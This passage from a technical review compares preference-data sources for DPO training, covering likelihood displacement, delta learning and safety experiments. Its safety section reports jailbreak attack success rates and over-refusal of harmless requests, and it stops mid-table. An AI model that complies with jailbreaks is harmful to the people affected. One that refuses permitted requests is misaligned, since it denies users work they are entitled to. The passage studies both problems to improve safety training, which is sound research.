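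They also tested the models on general chat, which is very different from summarizing Reddit posts. On AlpacaEval 2, SquaredPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.2% and DPO had 29.6%. Their MT-Bench scores were 7.924 and 7.925. But these tests used the models after one epoch, when the summaries showed no difference either. The four-epoch models would have been a better test of whether displacement hurts a model on unfamiliar prompts.

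### Changing the optimizer

Displacement can also be reduced without changing the preference objective. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training technique that first nudges the parameters in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then computes the update from there. It steers training towards flat regions, where small changes in the parameters make little difference to the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* applies the nudge only to the output layer $W$, which adds 2–3% to the training time:

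$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\lVert\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert},\;\theta\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the nudge and $\theta$ is all the other parameters. The paper tracked the chosen response, the rejected response and the model's most confident response, to which the squeezing effect should move the lost probability. The method raised the probability of chosen responses, slowed its fall for rejected ones and stopped it from rising for the most confident response, both in Pythia-2.8B trained on Reddit summaries and in GPT-2 trained on answers to questions.

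Scores also improved. Pythia's win rate against the SFT model rose from 70.5% to 72.3% on HH-RLHF and from 84.2% to 89.6% on the summaries. Mistral-7B, trained on UltraFeedback, rose from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and from 5.49 to 5.79 on MT-Bench. In the rerun of the refusal experiment, the method kept Gemma's refusal rate slightly above its starting value, at 81.4% on the training prompts and 75.4% on the held-out ones. Combining it with CHES filtering raised the rates to 93.2% and 87.7%. With the nudge size set to $\rho = 0.01$, however, the HH-RLHF win rate fell to 65.5%, below that of plain DPO.

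Of these interventions, this one comes closest to testing the squeezing account, because it stopped the growth in probability of the response central to that account. But it doesn't isolate the cause. Sharpness-aware minimization also improves ordinary supervised learning, where there are no rejected responses to push down, and the Mistral model ended in a flatter region than the one trained without the nudge. The better scores may therefore have come from flatness, with or without the change in where the probability went.

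## Experiments that change who wrote the preference pairs

A model can still write good answers after training has lowered the probability of the chosen responses, so researchers can't decide which preference pairs to use from probabilities alone. A more direct test is to train copies of one model on pairs from different writers and compare what the copies can do. In most of the experiments below, researchers fixed the pairs before training started, and in one they fixed them before each of two rounds.

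### Textbook solutions, Qwen's answers and the model's own work

Yan and colleagues scored the Baichuan2 models whose log-probabilities they had measured. The models had trained on pairs of MATH solutions, in all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. The off-policy chosen responses were textbook solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones were Qwen1.5-7B's answers.

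The test sets were 2,000 held-out MATH problems and the 1,072 problems of SuperCLUE-Math, which supplied no training data. GPT-4 graded each solution from 1 to 5. A solution with a correct answer gets a 5 if its reasoning is correct and complete, and a 4 if its reasoning is missing or very long-winded. The table gives the percentage of solutions that scored 5.

| Source of the pair | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE-Math | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE-Math |
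|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Both on-policy | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Only rejected on-policy | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Only chosen on-policy | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Neither on-policy | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

On-policy pairs raised the 13B model's scores on both tests, while off-policy pairs lowered them. The difference on SuperCLUE-Math is about 140 problems, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems.

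The 33B model shows no such advantage. Fully on-policy and fully off-policy training tied on SuperCLUE-Math, less than a point above the starting model. On MATH, all four kinds of pairs helped, and on-policy pairs beat off-policy ones by 1.3 points. If a score of 4 also counts as a success, off-policy pairs score slightly higher on MATH, at 38.1% against 37.5%.

The mixed pairs did the most damage to the 33B model, and only on the unfamiliar test, SuperCLUE-Math. Training the model to prefer textbook solutions to its own wrong answers raised its MATH score by 3.5 points but lowered its SuperCLUE-Math score by 7.3. A developer who tested only on held-out MATH problems would have thought the training had worked. Training the model to prefer its own solutions to Qwen's lowered its SuperCLUE-Math score for full marks by 4.7 points, but the share of correct answers did not fall, so the lost marks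 were for reasoning.

Yan and colleagues conclude that mixing in any off-policy data weakens DPO. The 13B results mostly fit this, but the 33B results don't, since the larger model did better on SuperCLUE-Math with fully off-policy pairs than with half on-policy ones.

### What else changed with the writer

The 13B model's "on-policy" pairs came from the 33B model, so its comparison is between answers from a stronger model in the same family and a mixture of textbook solutions and Qwen's answers. The "on-policy" pairs had a large advantage in this comparison, but they only tied with the mixture when a model was trained on its own answers. These results support using a stronger model from the same family at least as well as they support using on-policy data.

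The responses also differ in quality and style. A textbook solution is correct, but if it skips steps, a model that learns to imitate it could score lower on GPT-4's scale while still getting the answer right. GPT-4 had picked the on-policy rejected responses as the worst of eight, after the researchers removed problems on which all eight were similarly good or bad. The paper mentions no such check on Qwen's rejected answers, some of which may have been correct.

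GPT-4 both picked the on-policy responses and graded the tests, so the on-policy models, unlike the fully off-policy ones, had trained on the grader's own judgements of mathematical writing. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Programming problems

Xu and colleagues, who proved that DPO can reach every PPO solution, tested the effect of the distance between model and data by changing the model instead of the pairs. They ran DPO on both the pretrained CodeLlama-13B and a version after SFT on the task, which was closer to the preference data. The task was APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases for checking programs. They scored each model by the share of test problems it solved with at least one of five programs.

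| Starting and reference model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% |

SFT had already taught the model that was close to the data to solve these problems, and DPO added almost nothing. The paper gives the SFT model's scores at three levels of difficulty, and weighting them by the number of problems at each level gives about 12.7% before any DPO. The difference between 0.24% and 12.8% therefore doesn't show a large benefit from being close to the data.

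The same calculation gives about 8.5% for the pretrained model when its prompt contains a few worked examples. DPO seems to have removed most of that ability, although part of the drop may be because the DPO model was tested without examples. PPO from the same starting point reached 13.8%, so the pretrained model could learn the task.

The result was more extreme on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Xu and colleagues built the pairs from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, so neither response came from the model. CodeLlama-34B wrote 1,000 programs for each test problem, and the researchers checked them against the public examples and submitted ten. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, and the PPO model solved 22.4%. After one epoch of DPO, the model solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

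Pairs built from the model's own programs avoided the total collapse but still left the model at 3.2%, far below where it started, so who wrote the pairs can't be the whole explanation. A correct and an incorrect program for the same problem may share most of their text, and similarity between responses predicted displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The paper reports no probabilities that would test whether displacement happened with these programs. Bad labels are an unlikely cause of the drop with the model's own programs, because test cases decided which ones were correct.

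The test problems in both datasets are new to the model but of the same kind as the training problems. The results show that off-policy DPO can ruin a model's performance on the task it was trained on, but they don't show its effect on other tasks.

### Models that write worse than the dataset

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares off-policy and on-policy preference pairs while keeping the prompts and the judge the same. The off-policy pairs come from UltraFeedback, relabelled by PairRM, a small model that compares two responses. Each on-policy pair consists of two samples from the current model for an UltraFeedback prompt, also labelled by PairRM. Training has two rounds, and the paper tests every combination of sources across them. In the second round, the on-policy pairs come from the model that the first round produced.

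Of the three main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF before DPO, while Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) had only had SFT on a chat dataset. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each answer with a reference answer. These instructions are separate from the training prompts, but both sets are general chat requests.

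| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama improved more when trained on its own responses in every comparison. Zephyr did best when trained first on UltraFeedback's pairs and then on its own, scoring 14 points higher than after two rounds on its own pairs. Phi-2 got slightly worse after a first round on its own responses. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did better with off-policy pairs at every step.

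The paper explains this with two stages of alignment. In the first, "preference injection", the model has not yet learned the judge's preferences and rarely produces responses that match them, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model can already produce good responses and benefits from high-quality pairs, which it can write itself.

To find out which stage a model is in, a developer takes two of the model's responses and two of the dataset's for each prompt, and has the judge compare each of the model's with each of the dataset's. If the model wins more than half the comparisons, it is in the second stage and should train on its own responses. The printed formula gives the share the model loses, but the algorithm and the results fit this reading. Llama won 62% of its comparisons at the start, and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr won 40% at first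 and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback's pairs, and its own responses then became the better training data.

Across the five models, the rule picked the better of the two sources in 14 of 15 choices. But nine of these choices involve models that never reached a win rate of 10%, where a difference of a point or less could be chance. The one failure was Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its responses won 58% of comparisons when PairRM was the judge, yet off-policy pairs then helped it more. They won only 46% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, so the rule's answer depends on the judge as well as on the model.

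These results may have a simpler explanation than stages. The test only measures whether the judge prefers the model's responses or the dataset's. UltraFeedback's responses came from older models, so the judge will often prefer those of a recent model that has already had RLHF, but often won't prefer those of a small model that has only had SFT.

### A control with another model's pairs

However, response quality alone doesn't explain Zephyr's first round. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* includes a third set of pairs, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote for the same prompts. The pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses 58.8% of the time.

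| Pairs written by | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 | 12.5 |

The better-written Llama pairs helped the SFT model less than half as much as UltraFeedback's did, and about as much as Zephyr's own pairs did. The paper attributes this to diversity, which it measures by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. That difference measures contrast within pairs, so a dataset could score highly on it while covering a narrow range of topics. Two responses from Llama, like two from Zephyr, tend to resemble each other, whereas the responses in an UltraFeedback pair usually come from different models.

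Length may also have helped. Zephyr's answers more than doubled in average length after the UltraFeedback round but grew by only about 50% after a round on its own pairs. A model that writes short answers can't supply many long ones to learn from. The length-controlled score reduces the direct reward for longer text but doesn't remove the benefit of fuller answers.

After the first round, Llama's pairs gave about two thirds of the length-corrected gain that Zephyr's own pairs did. Before the correction, the win rates were almost the same, at 37.0% with Llama's pairs and 36.9% with Zephyr's. In this round, then, pairs from another model that also wrote well gave most of the benefit of on-policy data. The rest might depend on a model learning from its own text.

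### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* varies the chosen and rejected responses separately. It starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented version of Llama 3.1 trained with SFT but not DPO. The prompts come from Open Assistant 2 and UltraFeedback and do not appear in the SFT data. For each prompt, a large reward model ranked five responses from several sources as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs. The starting model scored 12.7.

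| Chosen over rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best over high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High over worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Low over worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response from the worst to the second best lowered the score on UltraFeedback by about 3 points, while changing the chosen response from the best to the second worst lowered it by almost 11.

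Improving the chosen response usually also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected one, so the paper uses extra datasets, built to separate these effects. Better responses in the chosen position raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points when the gap was nearly constant. More than tripling the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised the win rate only from 28.4 to 29.2.

The pattern is weaker outside chat. The paper also tested the models on GSM8K, general knowledge, truthfulness and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. On GSM8K, the models trained on the UltraFeedback mixtures all scored within about two points of each other. On IFEval, every Open Assistant mixture lowered the model's score from its 74.3 before DPO, but the drop was smaller when the chosen responses were better. The score fell to 72.3 when the best responses were preferred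 over the worst, and to 66.5 when low-quality responses were preferred over the worst.

### What DPO rewards when the writers differ

The paper's theory helps to explain why the writer matters. Suppose the dataset draws chosen responses from a distribution $q_c$ and rejected ones independently from $q_r$. Response $a$ then beats response $b$ with frequency $q_c(a)\,q_r(b)$ and loses to it with frequency $q_c(b)\,q_r(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the margin between the two equals the log of the ratio of these frequencies, which gives

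$$\hat r(y) = \log\frac{q_c(y \mid x)}{q_r(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q_c(y \mid x)}{q_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO rewards whatever is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Its formula has no term for quality, so if one writer supplied all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, DPO rewards every habit that distinguishes the first writer from the second, useful or not.

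When the preference pairs rank textbook solutions above the model's own answers, DPO rewards writing like a textbook and penalizes the model's usual style, even in correct solutions. This could be why the 33B Baichuan2 model got worse on SuperCLUE-Math after such training. It doesn't explain the smaller drop when the model's own solutions were chosen over Qwen's, since that training favoured the model's style.

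The paper also shows that DPO with a small $\beta$ is close to ordinary SFT when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model. The factor $k$, which sets the strength of each update, starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair. With equal weights, the pushes against the model's own samples average to zero, because the model's probabilities must sum to 1, and only the pull towards the chosen responses remains.

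In an experiment consistent with this, the model reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 with this kind of DPO and 35.8% with SFT on the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback. So when the chosen response comes from an outside source and the rejected one is sampled from the model being trained, the model may learn mostly by imitating the chosen response. The approximation is less accurate when a judge selects the worst samples, as in the MATH experiment, because the pushes then no longer cancel.

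### Adding a few of the model's own responses

A developer can mix on-policy and off-policy data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* replaced 10% or 20% of an off-policy dataset with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. The effect depended on the chosen responses.

| Chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Low quality | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

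When the chosen responses were good, a tenth of the data was enough to raise the win rate by almost 5 points, compared with 3 points from changing the quality of every rejected response. Who wrote the rejected response may therefore matter more than how bad it is, which fits the idea that a model benefits from seeing its own mistakes marked as bad. The other benchmarks gave mixed results. With the good chosen responses, the GSM8K score rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

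*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a full training recipe, reached a similar conclusion. For each prompt, four models from a large pool generated responses, and GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response.

The developers compared a completely off-policy dataset, one they called strictly on-policy, and a mixture of the two. In the strictly on-policy pairs, one response came from the 8B SFT model and the other from a different model, so none of the three datasets contains pairs written entirely by the SFT model. Including on-policy data improved the average benchmark score. The final dataset for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs, and the developers label 19,444 of them (about 7%) as on-policy.

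The same paper also tested whether the choice of judge matters. Five language models labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and DPO on each set of labels gave average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. This makes it less likely that switching between strong language-model judges explains the larger differences between sources. It doesn't show what happens when a language model replaces human judges.

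### New prompts and repeated prompts

*Tulu 3* also tests the effect of changing the prompts. It compares 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen during SFT with prompts from the same datasets that SFT had left out. The unused prompts gave slightly better results after DPO, and a combination of new and reused prompts worked best. Because both groups came from the same datasets, the test measures the value of new examples of familiar requests, not transfer to a new domain.

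Adding unique prompts also helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Pairing UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt in every possible way expands the dataset from about 64,000 pairs to 383,000. Training on the larger dataset gave about the same average performance, with slight drops on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading test. The extra pairs only add comparisons among the same four responses, so this result does not show that covering more responses is useless.

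Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they narrowed the data. Training on only the "helpful-base" part of HH-RLHF gave Llama-2-7B an average reward of 0.544, barely above the SFT model's 0.532, while the full dataset gave 0.615. PPO's average reward also fell, from 0.718 to 0.602. The smaller dataset has fewer pairs as well as less variety, so either or both could explain the lower rewards.

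The Tülu results need some caution as evidence about new tasks, because the developers chose the final mixture for its average score on a set of development benchmarks, and part of its lead may be due to luck on those benchmarks. Their best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B. They suspect the 70B gained more because models weaker than it wrote most of UltraFeedback, which agrees with the finding that strong models learn little from responses worse than their own.

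### Learning from two weaker models

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can learn a lot through DPO from the responses of two models that are both worse than it is. This is evidence that the quality of the chosen response doesn't limit what DPO can teach. The paper's hypothesis is that the difference in quality between the two responses, the delta, can be enough to improve a model even when imitating the better response would make it worse.

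They first removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama models on the rest, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. The table gives the average score over eight benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, coding and other skills.

| Model | Before | SFT on weak chosen responses | DPO on weak pairs |
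|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO's gains were small, but SFT on the same chosen responses clearly made the model worse. A second experiment, in which Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in a model's answers to held-out prompts, shows the mechanism much more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average.

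| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, as expected from imitation. DPO pushed it towards more and more headings, until it turned nearly every word into one, which no response in the data did. DPO had therefore moved probability onto unseen responses in a consistent direction set by the pairs. The random scatter that Yan and colleagues proposed would not produce this pattern.

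The formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* predicts this kind of overshoot, even though that paper calls it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones. Suppose 60% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected ones contain a numbered list, and the reference model includes one in half of its responses. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy writes lists 60% of the time, the same rate as the chosen responses, so the odds of a list are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, and the best policy writes lists 98% of the time. Training normally stops well before that point, but it moves the model in that direction. The overshoot helps only if more of the same feature is better.

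### The model's own answers over a smaller sibling's

Most developers care more about general quality than about the number of headings, so Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 50,000 prompts and used its answers as the chosen responses. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The 8B model was therefore trained on chosen responses no better than those it could already write.

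DPO raised the model's average over the eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small enough to doubt, but because reversing the preferences lowered the average, the gain is unlikely to be a general effect of DPO training.

These pairs, like some in the MATH experiment, have only the chosen response on-policy. In that experiment, such pairs lowered the 13B model's scores and the 33B model's score on SuperCLUE-Math. Style may explain the different outcome. Two models from one family write alike, so their answers differ mostly in quality. Qwen and Baichuan2 have less in common, so DPO may learn to avoid Qwen's style along with its mistakes. Nobody has tested this by comparing rejected responses of equal quality from inside and outside the family.

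### Delta learning in full training recipes

The larger test replaced the preference data in the Tülu 3 recipe. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but took every chosen response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and every rejected one from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Because the larger model's response always counted as better, they didn't need GPT-4o to label the pairs, which saved about $10,000. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

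The resulting 8B model matched Tülu 3 on a suite of 11 benchmarks that includes MATH and tests of general knowledge. It was trained entirely on off-policy pairs, written by models no stronger than itself, so on-policy data is not necessary for good results on standard benchmarks. The comparison does not show whether on-policy pairs would have done better, and the recipe also benefited from prompts that Tülu 3's developers had already selected for their effect on benchmark scores.

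The Qwen3 pairs that Lambert describes for Olmo 3 use the same idea with a much wider gap in model size, 32 billion parameters against 0.6 billion. Their chosen responses come from a strong model, so any gain could come from imitating that model as well as from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen response only has to be about as good as what the model already writes. Above that threshold, the size of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from experiments on the same starting model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the chosen responses. The best ones in that paper could teach the model things it couldn't yet do, whereas Geng and colleagues used answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, which offered an 8B model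 little to imitate. The tests also differ. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found large effects of chosen quality on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, while Geng and colleagues judged their delta learning recipe on an average that also includes mathematics and knowledge.

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen response was low-quality and the rejected one was the worst still doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 12.7 to 25.8. Better chosen responses raised it further.

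## Safety experiments: refusals and harmful prompts under different data

Developers also use preference pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A trained model may still comply, particularly with adversarial prompts written to get around its training (jailbreaks). It may also over-refuse, rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a painkiller. A model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request, so a safety score means little without a measure of helpfulness or over-refusal.

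### Filtering the pairs in SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs that labels each response as safe or unsafe and records which response in a pair is more helpful and which is safer. They used the more helpful response as the preferred response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and changed the data step by step. Evaluation models released with the dataset scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the dataset's developers, which scores 0.

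| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses, then DPO on all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Self-generated pairs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
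| Self-generated pairs, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Self-generated pairs, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise in safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller gap between the model and the data, but the extra SFT probably explains some of the rise. Elsewhere they report a safety rate of 52.1% for a Llama-2-7B SFT model, apparently the one trained on the safe responses, so SFT alone may account for about 10 of the 16 points.

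When both responses in a pair are unsafe, training rewards a harmful answer for being less harmful than another. Removing these pairs made the DPO model both safer and more helpful. Then removing the pairs of two safe responses raised safety again but lowered helpfulness by over 5 points, because only those pairs had been judged on helpfulness. Under PPO, helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 5.88 without the unsafe pairs, then fell to −8.04 without the safe ones, and the model often declined to answer at all. The loss therefore comes from the data and not from anything peculiar to DPO. However, PPO's safety rate was highest with no filtering, at 99.5%.

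The self-generated pairs come from iterative DPO, with a learned reward model as the judge and a new reference model each round. Compared with training on the unfiltered dataset, the first round improved safety by 15 points, though it also changed the judge. Filtering the off-policy pairs improved safety by 24 points. From the second round on, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

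### Pairs from one model or several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared sources of preference pairs on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. With 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five general benchmarks varied by only two points at most between sources. They then repeated the comparison with 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts and tested the models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

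| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the model itself, ranked by a reward model | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14 |
| Best and worst from eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22 |
| The dataset's original pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 | 26 |
| Best and worst from six models, ranked by a reward model | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28 |
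| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger open model's over the model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55 |
| The dataset's chosen response over the model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 57 |

Training on self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate on every model. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, and repeating the experiment with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF supported this conclusion.

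The bottom three rows overstate the effect of the source, however, because the outside response always counted as better and nobody checked which response was safer. All six models had already had SFT on 50,000 SafeRLHF examples, so some of their own responses were probably good refusals that these recipes marked as bad. The dataset's chosen response can also be harmful, only less so than the rejected one. The fairer comparison is among the three recipes with a reward model as judge, where the model's own pairs lead by 8 to 14 points on average instead of about 40. That is still a sizeable advantage, though with 100 prompts a gap of a few points on any one model could be chance.

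The ranking also depends on how attack success is measured. A cruder test counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. On this test, models trained on the eleven-model pairs had the lowest average attack success rate, 36%, compared with 54% for those trained on self-generated pairs. Models trained on their own pairs often refuse in unusual words, which the phrase list misses, so GPT-4o is probably the better judge. But Wang and colleagues didn't test over-refusal, and some of the safest models may refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones.

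### Superficial cues

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to how easily a model can distinguish chosen from rejected responses. When GPT-4o wrote all the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, whereas with self-generated pairs it fell slowly. They also trained a simple linear classifier, which separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. For self-generated pairs, its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped.

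The formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* would predict this result when GPT-4o writes all the chosen responses. The model being trained can lower the loss by sounding more like GPT-4o, including when it answers a harmful request.

Across all six models and seven recipes, attack success was lowest at a moderate level of separability. Wang and colleagues suspect that when chosen and rejected responses were very hard to separate, the safety signal was too weak or the labels were contradictory. Similarly, in general chat, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) improved DPO by dropping the pairs that were hardest for models to learn (*Principled Data Selection for Alignment*).

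They couldn't identify the cue, though. Training on pairs that set the dataset's chosen response above the model's own gave an attack success rate of 51%, and they tried three corrections to these pairs. Equalizing average length changed the rate to 49%, removing formatting marks to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses to 53%. Some subtler feature of style could be responsible, but so could the bad labels, which none of these corrections would fix. A refusal and a harmful answer should be easy to tell apart, so easy separation is not harmful in itself.

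### Newer models

Later work mostly supports the caution about outside responses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of small models, compares two kinds of chosen response, with the rejected response coming from the developers' own SFT model in both cases. Human-written refusals made the model refuse too much and lose other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote itself, under a system prompt instructing it to refuse, caused neither problem. The report attributes the difference to the low probability that the model gave to the human-written text. This comparison is cleaner than most because only the chosen response changed, but the report gives no figures.

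The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent use of this approach. The developers sampled four responses to each safety prompt from the SFT model and had a judge model score them from 1 to 5. They kept a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and at least one point higher than the worst. This rule excludes pairs in which both responses are clearly unsafe, much as Xu and colleagues' filter did.

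Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) report the strongest counterexample to a general rule about self-generated data in *When Do Model Internals Help?* They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with DPO on 5,406 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe response, both written by other models. They then tested the trained models on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark, using two kinds of adversarial prompt. Average attack success fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for one kind and from 28.8% to 1.7% for the other.

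The make-up of the preference pairs mattered more than their number. The table shows the smaller Qwen model's attack success rate on the second kind of adversarial prompt. Before training, this rate was 34.9%.

| Pairs used | From the full dataset | One safe, one unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| All available | 9.9% (63,094 pairs) | 0.3% (5,406 pairs) |

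The model trained on the full dataset also had far more training steps, but still did worse. On Llama-3.1, the filtered pairs brought both attack success rates to zero, compared with 2.9% and 12.5% for the full dataset, with about the same over-refusal. These results agree with Xu and colleagues' filtering result and extend it to newer models and much harder prompts. They also fit Razin and colleagues' finding that refusals fell when most pairs consisted of two similar responses. The model itself had generated the responses in those pairs, so self-generated data need the same filtering.

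Self-generated pairs can also have no effect on refusals. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. Two used pairs from other sources. The third paired the model's own refusals with its own harmful answers. By the end of that training, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

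Likelihood displacement was not the cause, because the chosen refusals became more likely during training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their average implicit reward of 0.85 means they became about 5,000 times as likely, and the margin of 1.03 means the ratio of refusal to compliance grown about 30,000-fold. But a model that started out a million times as likely to comply as to refuse would still comply nearly every time after this change. The learning rate was also a fiftieth of the one Guan and colleagues used, so stronger training on the same pairs might have worked.

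SFT on refusals did work. The second generation of the model refused 97.2% of 218 held-out harmful requests and wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 other requests. SFT directly raises the probability of a refusal, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses is wide enough.

### Self-generated refusals in reasoning models

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested self-generated data with SFT instead of DPO, on models that reason at length before answering. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and instructed it to refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and then trained the model on those responses without the instruction. The table compares this with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written by a larger model. WildJailbreak is a set of adversarial prompts, and XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests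 that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Refusals, harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 29.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-generated | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B, before | 49.7% | 0.4% |
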